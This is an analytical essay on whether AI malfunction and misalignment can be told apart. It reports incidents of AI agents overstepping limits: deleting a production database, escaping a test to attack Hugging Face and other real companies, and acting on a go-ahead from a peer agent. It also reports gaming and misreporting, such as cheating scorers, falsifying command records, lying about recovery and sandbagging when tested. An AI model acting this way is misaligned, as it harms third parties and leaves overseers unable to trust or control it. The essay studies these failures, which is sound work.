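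One of their remarks even supports Apollo's claim that alignment would not be enough. Their main idea for preventing misalignment is *informed oversight*. If overseers knew everything the system knew when it produced an output, and approved only the outputs they should, they could rule out misalignment. But if the system designed a chemical compound with destructive properties that neither it nor anyone else expected, the overseers could know everything the system knew and still miss the danger. Shah and colleagues say that such cases need a different approach.

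### Failures of competence and failures of objectives

Two influential accounts of the danger from AI exclude malfunctions from the start. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines an argument that AI will lead to an existential catastrophe by 2070. The argument first claims that people will be able to build powerful AI systems that make and carry out plans, and that they will have strong incentives to do so. It then claims that aligned systems of this kind will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. According to the argument, some misaligned systems will seek power over people, this will escalate until humanity is disempowered, and the disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

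Carlsmith's argument excludes malfunctions once it turns to alignment. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his premises as concerning systems that seek power in unintended ways "because of problems with their objectives". A system that wrecks a power grid through incompetence has not done this. Carlsmith suggests that damage from power-seeking would count as high-impact at a trillion dollars, roughly 700 times Apollo's lower limit for loss of control, but a malfunction that cost two trillion dollars would still not satisfy the premise. This exclusion gives no reason to think malfunctions are safe.

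The alignment researcher Paul Christiano bases the distinction on what a system is trying to do. In a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, he called a system aligned if it is "trying to do what you want it to do" and misaligned if it isn't. In his stereotypical bad case, a system wants to fill the world with paperclips while people want humanity to flourish. An assistant that misreads a label and orders the wrong medicine is aligned in his sense, because it was trying to order the right one.

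Christiano prefers this narrow definition because he considers errors of competence less urgent and expects them to need very different techniques. He acknowledges that an aligned system could still make a catastrophic mistake. His preference is a judgement about how researchers should divide their work, and Apollo could accept it while insisting that someone has to work on errors of competence.

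A test based on what an AI is trying to do can also classify a case differently from one based on what it knows. Suppose training has left an assistant falsely believing that its user always wants the cheapest option, so it books a flight on a dangerous airline. For Christiano, the assistant is aligned but mistaken, because it was trying to do what the user wanted. For Shah and colleagues, the false belief is an intrinsic reason, so the case is probably misalignment. On Apollo's definition, the case is a pure malfunction if the assistant's goal was to serve the user and only its belief was wrong.

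Researchers who classify AI risks commonly make a similar separation. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,612 risks from 65 existing classifications and sorted them into seven domains. The domain covering the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems has one category for "lack of capability or robustness" and another for "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The first contains 9 per cent of the risks and appears in 56 per cent of the documents, while the second contains 7 per cent and appears in 48 per cent.

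These figures measure how often people list a risk, not how likely or serious it is. They do suggest that robustness failures are hardly neglected, at least in general lists of AI risks. Slattery and colleagues also do not treat such failures as necessarily small. In another category, for dangerous capabilities, they name three ways these capabilities could lead to mass harm: malicious people, misaligned systems and "failure in the AI system". The last is close to what Stix and colleagues have in mind.

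### Why a fault is easier to repair than an opponent

The best argument for keeping the two problems apart is that only a misaligned system might adapt to get around a repair. An agent whose goal is to delete complaints about its work might find another method when engineers block the first, whereas a wrong file path stays fixed once they correct it.

The difference between random errors and misalignment greatly affects how much safeguards help. Suppose three independent checks each miss one dangerous action in ten. A random error gets past all three about once in a thousand times. A misaligned system that understands the checks can look for an action that all three would miss, and if it finds one, the chance of getting through is close to 100 per cent. Adding a fourth check of the same quality would cut the risk from random errors by another factor of ten, but it would help against the misaligned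 system only if it caught the action that the other three miss.

Misalignment also makes tests less reliable. A faulty system should fail about as often in a test as in use under the same conditions, but a misaligned system might behave well because it recognises the test. There is some laboratory evidence for this. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when they are being evaluated, and that some scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Penalising a model's attempts to evade oversight may teach it to evade the monitoring instead, whereas repairing a glitch token has never had that effect.

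When a malfunction becomes rarer after a repair, the yearly risk has really fallen. With a misaligned system, seeing fewer incidents might only mean that it has become better at hiding them.

Some faults are hard to repair because they appear so rarely that engineers can't reproduce them, and a repair can introduce a new defect. If the checks share a weakness, a random error will also pass all three more often than once in a thousand times. But these difficulties don't grow in response to the engineers' efforts, as those posed by an intelligent opponent might.

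### Failures that leave no time for repair

Apollo's defenders can reply that repair takes time, and that a failure may do its damage before anyone starts fixing it. Let D be the time a failure takes to do all its damage, and R the time people take to notice and stop it. If the damage builds up at a constant rate, R/D of it occurs before people stop the failure, or all of it if R is longer than D.

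Suppose an accounting system would corrupt a bank's records over 30 days, but the staff notice and stop it after one day. About 3 per cent of the damage occurs. If the system were misaligned and hid what it was doing for a month, all the damage would occur, because concealment delays the staff's response. But a grid controller that shuts down a region in two minutes also does all its damage if the operators need ten minutes to react, even if it conceals nothing and doesn't resist them. Bengio and colleagues accept the general point when they write that failures of AI agents could cause harm "with no opportunity for human intervention".

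Some damage also continues after the system has stopped. If an AI system designs an organism that spreads and somebody releases it, switching off the computer won't stop the organism. Nor will it stop a missile already in the air. Shah and colleagues' two exceptions, for dangerous technologies and military applications, both include such cases.

The reply shows that an absence of resistance doesn't guarantee safety. Fast failures can still be managed, because a shield can check an action before the system carries it out, and a pure malfunction doesn't involve any attempt to get around the shield. But the shield has to be in place beforehand, so somebody has to foresee at least what kind of action would be dangerous.

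It is also doubtful whether such a failure would be a loss of control. If the operators can switch the grid controller off after the blackout, Bengio and colleagues would presumably call the event a reliability failure with terrible consequences, while Stix and colleagues might still count it as bounded loss of control. The classification affects what the example can show. A fast malfunction could show that aligned AI might still cause a disaster, but to show that people could lose control of the AI system itself, Apollo would need a malfunction that also kept people from stopping it, like the bug that disabled the stop command.

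## The view that the division between malfunction and misalignment is unsound

Apollo's argument and the objections to it both assume that a failure is either a pure malfunction or misalignment. There are three main reasons to doubt this. A software bug can give a system a wrong goal, whether a system has a goal at all may depend on how we describe it, and some accidents happen even when no part of the system has failed.

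### A bug that reversed the reward

In 2019 Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make GPT-2 write more cheerful fiction (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). They gave the model short excerpts from books and had it continue each one for 24 tokens. People compared four continuations at a time and picked the most positive and happy. The researchers used 5,000 of these choices to train a second network, called a reward model, to predict what people would prefer. They then trained GPT-2 to write text that the reward model scored highly. In a test, people preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 88 per cent of the time.

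A model that chases such a score without restraint soon writes nonsense (one of theirs produced "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily"). The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for a continuation, π is the probability that the model in training assigns to it, ρ is the probability that the original model assigns to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model in training often produces something the original would almost never produce, π is much larger than ρ and the penalty is high.

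Then somebody reorganised the code and introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues write that this alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. They don't print the faulty code, but their account makes sense if the whole of R changed sign. That would have rewarded GPT-2 both for gloomy text and for drifting away from normal English. Flipping the penalty a second time restored it:

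R′ = −r − β log(π/ρ)

Ideal training under R produces a model that gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ × e<sup>r/β</sup>. Under R′ the exponent becomes −r/β, so the model still starts from ordinary English but favours the continuations that people like least.

The instructions had told the people rating the text to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. GPT-2 quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the training and found out only when it had finished. They suggest a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, so that any rater could stop the training.

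This case seems to belong on both sides of the division. The cause was an ordinary software bug that nobody knew about, which fits Apollo Research's description of a pure malfunction. But the resulting model competently and consistently produced what its developers wanted it to avoid, which looks like misalignment.

The same kind of reversal can even be misuse. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how researchers took an AI system for designing harmless drugs and deliberately changed it to reward toxicity. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000 possible chemical weapons. Those researchers presumably meant no harm, but someone else could make the same change to build a weapon.

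Smaller reversals occur when people's preferences are recorded the wrong way round in training data, which Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) call "ubiquitous" in *When Human Preferences Flip*. A few wrong labels among many should have much less effect than a reversed sign, but even a small number may have a large effect if they all err in the same direction. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that 1,000 harmful preference pairs from a single subject area reversed a modern reward model's preferences in seven others.

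### Flawed data and emergent misalignment

Flawed training data can also change how a language model behaves on subjects unrelated to the data. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole, then asked it about other matters, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, whereas the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the training data presented the insecure code as educational.

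*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports similar results from training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than obviously wrong advice, and subtle errors are the ones a company is most likely to overlook in its data.

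In another experiment, they deliberately came close to repeating the sign error by training o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. This also led to broad misalignment in many of the subject areas they tried. A "bad boy persona" appeared in some of the models' written reasoning.

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training on bad advice, using a tool that breaks the activity down into 2.1 million features. The feature with the most influence on the misalignment was one they call the "toxic persona" feature. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model became misaligned, and when they weakened it in the misaligned models, the misalignment decreased. This suggests that the bad data brought out a character the model could already imitate, more than it broke the model.

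It is less clear that the model acquired a goal. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines emergent misalignment as "coherent, goal-directed misbehavior", but most of the evidence consists of answers to separate questions. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent or promotes something illegal or unethical. A model can meet this criterion by recommending a bank robbery, even if it pursues no aim from one conversation to the next.

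These experiments do at least separate harmful answers from incoherent ones. Betley and colleagues introduced a method, also used in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), in which another model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so garbled text doesn't count. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) uses almost the same thresholds.

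But malfunction and misalignment tend to occur together. The longer Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for inaccurate answers, the more misaligned and incoherent it became, and they had to choose versions from before the incoherence became too frequent. When they trained models on flawed text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the trained model was also slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

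### Why a cause doesn't settle the kind of failure

Defenders of the division can reply that it concerns what a system is like when it fails, rather than how it became that way. Apollo Research lists several possible causes of misalignment, including a badly specified goal, and a bug in the training code can be another. In the case of the sign error, the training program malfunctioned and produced a separate system, the language model, which was misaligned.

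The reply works as a matter of definition, and the distinction has practical value. Correcting the corrupted file path would repair the agent that deletes the wrong files, but correcting the sign in OpenAI's code would not have repaired the model that had already learned from the reversed reward. That model needed new training, which can be easy. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code by training the model on 200 harmless examples.

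But the reply is a problem for Apollo's larger argument, in which Apollo imagines that researchers have solved alignment and only pure malfunctions remain. If an unknown bug can give a system a wrong goal, nobody can guarantee alignment without ruling out such bugs, and Apollo thinks unknown failures are extraordinarily hard to rule out. Developers can avoid part of this problem by examining the finished model, whatever caused its behaviour. In 2019, a glance at GPT-2's output was enough to reveal that something was wrong, though a less conspicuous goal might escape notice.

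### Whether a goal depends on the description

Suppose a thermostat should keep a room at 20 degrees but keeps it at 18. Its thermometer may read two degrees too high, which is a malfunction, or its target may be 18, which is a wrong goal. The thermostat heats the room when T + e < s, where T is the temperature, e is the thermometer's error and s is the target. This is equivalent to T < s − e, so we can't tell from the heating alone whether the thermometer or the target is wrong.

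An engineer can find a thermostat's target by inspecting it, but a neural network has no such setting to inspect, so researchers usually infer its goal from its behaviour. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem with the coin-collecting agent described earlier, which played a game called CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. They call the agent's failure goal misgeneralization because the agent kept its skill at avoiding enemies and obstacles but used it to reach the end of the level instead of the coin.

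In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. An observer who saw only the standard agent's score could easily mistake it for an agent that wanted the coin but played badly.

It is also hard to say what goal the agent had instead. Langosco and colleagues' agent combined an actor, which chose the moves, with a critic, which estimated how promising each situation was. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall that ended the level, and the coin made no noticeable difference to them. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 cases, although the critic's estimate peaked just before it. The critic's estimates fit the goal of reaching the wall, but the actor behaved as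 if its goal was to move right.

Langosco and colleagues' definition doesn't require a single answer. It compares two explanations of a system's behaviour: that it is an *agent* moving towards some goal, or that it is a *device* following a fixed rule. If the agent explanation makes the observed moves more probable and the system still earns little reward, its goal has misgeneralized. They tried this on a small grid, where lower numbers mean a better fit:

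| Behaviour | Misfit as an agent | Misfit as a device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to where the target used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck when it starts somewhere new | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the target wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The system in the middle row had merely lost its skill. It had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere, so no goal explained its moves well.

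This answers the objection that attributing goals is arbitrary. Saying that GPT-3 had the goal of answering "distribute" would not help us predict any of its other answers. But if we say that the CoinRun agent has the goal of moving right, we can predict what it will do on levels it has never seen. Whether a system has a goal may be a matter of degree, but some descriptions of its goal are still much better than others.

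The test has serious limits, which Langosco and colleagues acknowledge. It needs a list of possible goals and their initial probabilities, and the calculation quickly becomes impossible in complex settings. They also find it hard to distinguish a loss of skill from a wrong goal in systems that learn from labelled examples. An image classifier that relies on the background may have failed to recognise the object or competently learned to recognise backgrounds.

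Malfunction and misalignment can also have the same remedy. More varied training is a standard remedy for a lack of skill, and it can also help with a wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the agent by placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. Langosco and colleagues still consider a wrong goal potentially more dangerous than a lack of skill, because a capable agent can use its skill to cause arbitrarily bad results.

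### Accidents without a failed part

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however careful people are, because the parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and events follow one another too quickly for anyone to intervene. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested it was shut. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Perrow called such accidents normal because he thought they followed from the design of the system, not because they were frequent.

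Perrow's accidents involve small failures, but Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that an accident can happen without any. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The probable explanation is that the legs shook as they unfolded, and the software mistook the resulting signal for a landing and switched off the engines too early. The legs and the software both met their specifications. Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control, in which people, machines and rules together have to keep a system within safe limits.

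On this view, looking for a catalyst is a mistake. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* follows Leveson in arguing that investigators should ask why control had become inadequate rather than concentrate on the event that triggered the accident. If the weaknesses in control remain, another event will probably trigger an accident. Apollo partly agrees, since it recommends avoiding a state of vulnerability.

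*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies Leveson's method to AI. It identifies about 250 ways control could fail and sorts them into about 30 groups. In some, a procedure takes too long, or the person in charge knows the safe action but would suffer for taking it. Neither requires the AI system to malfunction or to have a wrong goal. In another, someone receives false signals about the state of the system, which could come from a broken sensor or a deceptive AI.

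The best reply is that people still need to know whether a failure came from malfunction or misalignment, because the two may need different safeguards. A second sensor would probably expose a broken one, but a deceptive system might falsify both signals. Leveson's approach can therefore include the division as a question about one part of the system, though that approach does show that the division can't cover every cause of an accident.

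### The dispute over accident, misuse and misalignment

A related dispute is over whether to sort AI disasters into accidents and misuse. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects that "accident" suggests something unpredictable, when the risk may have been obvious and developers didn't take it seriously enough. He argues that "a known side-effect is not an accident". He also thinks the word draws attention away from the incentives that push developers to be less careful.

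Several commenters on Krueger's post disagreed. John Wentworth associates industrial accidents with just such obvious risks, and Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep a way to say whether the people who switched on a dangerous AI had wanted the result, because newcomers often assume they did.

Krueger's complaint applies to pure malfunction as well. If people attribute such failures to a "previously unknown quantity", as Apollo does, a company could use the term to excuse a failure it should have foreseen. This is another reason to leave ignorance out of the definition, but it doesn't show that malfunction and misalignment are the same.

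In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he did at OpenAI, Richard Ngo (2024) proposed abandoning a different distinction, the one between misuse and misalignment. Once AI systems act independently, a person can misuse one by telling it to do something harmful. The system's behaviour may then look just like that of a misaligned system, except at the very beginning.

Ngo adds that the technical work overlaps, since detecting a model that is waiting to change its behaviour resembles detecting a hidden trigger that an attacker has planted. He thinks that who is involved often matters more for governments, because a misaligned system on a single server poses a different problem from one that a major military has deployed widely. He prefers to speak of a "misaligned coalition", a group of people and AI systems that tries to seize power illegitimately, whoever is in charge of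 it.

A pure malfunction, such as a corrupted file path, doesn't fit this description because it involves no attempt to seize anything. Under Ngo's proposal, it matters less whether the harmful result is wanted by a person or by an AI system, but it still matters whether either wants it.

### Two questions instead of one

Much of the confusion comes from using one label for both the origin of a failure and its nature. What caused the failure is a separate question from whether the resulting system pursues an unintended goal. For the first question, the car industry's distinction between something that departs from its specification and a design that was inadequate all along is useful.

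| | The system pursues an unintended goal | The system doesn't pursue an unintended goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Something departed from its specification** | GPT-2 after the sign error | The agent with the corrupted file path; the stuck valve at Three Mile Island |
| **The design or training was inadequate** | The CoinRun agent | SolidGoldMagikarp; the grid system that lost its skill; the Mars Polar Lander |

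Apollo's pure malfunctions are in the right-hand column and misalignment is in the left. The rows help with prevention, since checking the code might have caught the sign error but would not have helped with the CoinRun agent, whose code was correct. The columns help people decide what to do with a system that has already failed, because a wrong goal can remain after they have corrected its cause. To identify misuse, people must also ask whether somebody wanted the harm.

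Emergent misalignment is hard to classify. If a company trained a model on insecure code by mistake, the case belongs in the upper row because the data departed from what the company had specified. The column depends on whether a tendency to give malicious answers counts as a goal. Google DeepMind's criterion, which is based on what the system knows, might give a different classification.

Sometimes the developers' intention is unclear. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. This was a wrong goal only if the developers had wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the training was consistent with either goal. A developer and a deployer may also want different things. If a shop tells an assistant to recommend its most expensive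 products, but the developer meant the assistant to give impartial advice, the assistant's recommendations may follow the shop's intention and go against the developer's.

The upstream question also often has several answers. At Three Mile Island, the valve departed from its specification, but the misleading light was a design weakness. Both questions depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. GPT-2 pursued an unintended goal after the sign error, but the larger system that produced it, including the training program and the sleeping researchers, had simply malfunctioned.

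## Whether the two can be told apart in real incidents

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, and it attributed this mainly to a badly configured test environment. Six weeks later, after examining the same incidents more closely, it withdrew that judgement and called the models' behaviour misaligned. Whether investigators can tell malfunction from misalignment depends on what evidence they have and what it can prove.

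### Four tests

Suppose an agent has deleted a customer database. An investigator can check whether the agent does it again in the same situation, whether it stops once engineers fix a particular defect, whether it worked around obstacles to delete the data, and whether its recorded reasoning includes an aim.

Rerunning an incident does not reliably distinguish malfunction from misalignment. Repeated misbehaviour suggests an aim rather than a stray error, but some faults also repeat. A corrupted file path, for example, would lead the agent to the customer database every night. Misaligned behaviour can also be irregular, because language models usually generate text partly at random. If an agent misbehaves in one run out of a hundred, there is a 37 per cent chance that a hundred reruns will show no misbehaviour.

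In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues propose a measure of repeatability. They run each task several times, take the share of successes p, compute (2p − 1)² and average the result over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds at half of its tasks and always fails at the other half scores 1, while an agent that fails at random half the time on every task scores about 0, although both have the same average success rate. The score helps people decide whether they can rely on an agent, but it doesn't measure the agent's goals. An agent that deletes the database in every run is perfectly consistent, whether it does so because of a damaged path or because it wants to get rid of complaints.

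A repair, such as correcting the file path, is more informative because it tests a particular explanation. However, some repairs stop the behavior without removing its cause. Cutting off the agent's access to the database would also stop the deletions, even if the agent still had its reason for them. Investigators should repair the suspected defect but leave the agent able to do the same thing again. A repair can also fail even when the diagnosis was right, if a second defect has the same effect.

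When a database rejects an agent's command to delete it and the agent looks for another way, the agent is behaving as if it wants a result. It may still be pursuing a result its operator asked for, as when a damaged path leads an agent to the wrong files, so investigators also need to find out what the agent is pursuing. The absence of workarounds doesn't rule out misalignment, because a misaligned agent may never meet an obstacle.

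Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act, and it sometimes includes an explicit aim. But the chain of thought may leave out some of what influenced the model, and the reasoning it does include may justify an action the model would have taken anyway. Explanations the model gives afterwards are even weaker evidence, since it may be inferring them from the same log the investigator is reading.

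### Three bugs that made Claude worse

In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three unrelated bugs were responsible:

| Bug | Cause | Extent | Introduced | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Some requests went to servers configured for much longer texts | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour | 5 August | From 4 September |
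| Corrupted output | A wrong setting made very unlikely tokens probable | Not stated | 25 August | 2 September |
| Lost tokens | A bug in the compiler, which translates code for the chips, sometimes removed the best token | Not stated | Late August | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |

The corrupted output could include a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer. The first bug affected many more people than its initial share suggests. About 30 per cent of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Later messages in the same conversation tended to go there too, so some users were affected much more than others.

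The third bug shows that a repair can hide another defect. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its system sometimes dropped the most probable token, and added a workaround. Its engineers later traced this to a mismatch in numerical precision between parts of the calculation, which produced different results for which token was most probable. They fixed the mismatch in August and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a defect in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes gave completely wrong results. This defect appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and even on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

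Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, about three weeks after it introduced the first bug. Its standard tests hadn't caught the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different hardware, and Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. A routine change to how the company distributed requests among servers had sent many more requests to the wrong ones, but when complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with that change.

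This is a clear case of pure malfunction, although a rerun would have been a poor way to show that. The best evidence is that the mechanisms explain the symptoms, such as Thai characters, and that reversing the changes removed those symptoms. A greeting in the wrong language would serve no aim. A small doubt remains because Anthropic couldn't reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there only as a precaution.

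### The deleted database

The coding agent in Stix and colleagues' example, which wiped a production database against instructions in July 2025, came from the company Replit. The user, software investor Jason Lemkin, then published messages in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked". It also told him, falsely, that he couldn't restore the data. Replit responded by separating the databases its agents use for development from those that hold live data.

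At least two explanations fit. The agent may have lost track of the instruction during a long session, which would be a pure malfunction. Or it may have considered the instruction but given it too little weight relative to finishing its work, which looks more like misalignment. Separating the databases protects users in either case, so we can't tell from its success which explanation is right. We can't tell from the word "panicked" either, because it comes from an account the agent gave afterwards.

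A better experiment would return the agent to the moment before the deletion and repeat the instruction just before its next command. If the agent then didn't delete the data, forgetting would be the more likely cause. If it often deleted the data anyway, the problem would be how it weighs instructions.

Rabanser and colleagues present the case as a failure of reliability and exclude the alignment of an agent's values from their study. They measure safety by having a language model judge whether an agent broke a rule and how much harm this did. That may be enough for an operator who only wants to choose the safer of two agents. But someone who has to repair an agent needs to know why it broke the rule, because improving its memory for instructions won't help if it remembers them and breaks them anyway.

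### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, involved far more deliberate behaviour. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. Agents in the test reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

Several things had gone wrong with the test itself. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they shared a service for installing software. They could leave each other messages through it, and security flaws that OpenAI didn't know about gave them a way out of the test environment. OpenAI had also left out safeguards that it uses in its products, to measure the models' full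 ability. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that its staff investigated suspicious activity on 27 June and decided that the test didn't have to stop.

None of this explains what the agents did with the opportunity. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already found a way to get the expected answers by cheating, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. They attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

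METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined because they expected it to help them and their peers cheat. Early accounts were milder. In late July, Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and suggested that the models might not have regarded their behaviour as cheating. The employee may have been right that the models weren't aiming to do damage.

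The agent reasoning that OpenAI published in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supports this. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead it had no authority to give, and the first treated this as permission. Some agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. The refusals suggest that agents in this situation had enough information to see what was wrong, and make it hard to attribute a single fixed goal to all the agents.

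The agents' persistence supports the same conclusion. OpenAI closed known routes on 5 and 6 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found new routes. The impossible tasks clearly contributed to this. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Removing such tasks would probably have prevented most of the trouble by removing the temptation, but the agents might still have been willing to cheat.

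OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions of its products. This might mean that the test's set-up was at fault. But some of those instructions tell a model to stay within bounds, so the tendency would also fall if the models respect limits mainly when somebody states them.

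OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned and traces part of it to training. Over one training run, the model that drove the attack increasingly probed the systems around it when the intended tools didn't work, and the training rewarded some of these attempts. If the model's goal was to satisfy the scorer by any means, this is a case of flawed training producing an unintended goal. METR didn't check this part of the explanation, because the causes in training were outside its remit and it couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had withdrawn after the incident.

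METR also had to allow for false records. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command from the one it ran. The cases METR saw were small trials, though it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. The agents said they were trying to deceive the scorer, and they showed little interest in altering their recorded reasoning, so the chain of thought was probably the more trustworthy part of the record.

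### Anthropic's second reading

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs, and its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found. An outside company had built the tests. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company, it did have access. Each task was to break into a fictional target, and the instructions did not limit where Claude could look.

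The model Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company, then realised that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic concluded that these incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they met was part of the exercise.

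Anthropic based this conclusion largely on what the models had written. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the software would be wrong on the real internet, but then argued that it was not on the real internet, citing the year on the systems' clocks, 2026, as proof that they were staged. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

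The later assessment relied on a better kind of rerun, in which Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence in front of them. If a false belief had caused an attack, correcting the belief should have stopped it. When Anthropic made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real and assumed it had permission to attack. When Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

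A simple formula shows what this experiment separates. Suppose an agent chooses the action with the highest value of

V − λH

where V is how much the action helps with the task, H is the harm the agent expects it to do to others, and λ is the weight the agent gives to harm. An agent can do something terrible because it underestimates H, which is a mistake, or because its λ is too low, which means that it wants something different from what its developer wants. Raising H and watching the agent's choices helps to tell these apart. By this standard Opus 4.7 looks more like an agent that misjudged the situation, and Mythos 5 like one that gave harm too little weight.

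This also answers Anthropic's argument, made in July and partly repeated in September, that the models pursued no goal beyond their assigned task. The task may have been the right one, but an agent's goal also includes how much harm to others it will accept to complete the task. An agent with the assigned task and a λ close to zero fits Apollo's definition of misalignment.

Anthropic's main finding about Mythos 5 blurs the distinction between malfunction and misalignment. Anthropic calls the problem *biased reasoning*, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the preceding context, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. A model that lowers its estimate of H whenever the prospect of harm would otherwise stop it has a false belief, but has it because of what it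 is trying to do.

In July, Anthropic cautiously interpreted the internal research model's decision to stop its attack as a sign that newer models behave better. But the model continued the attack in most of the later reruns. The good outcome may have been luck, and nobody could have learned this from a single transcript.

A separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute suggests that the misconfiguration was not the only cause. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions online. As in Anthropic's tests, the model ran without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks.

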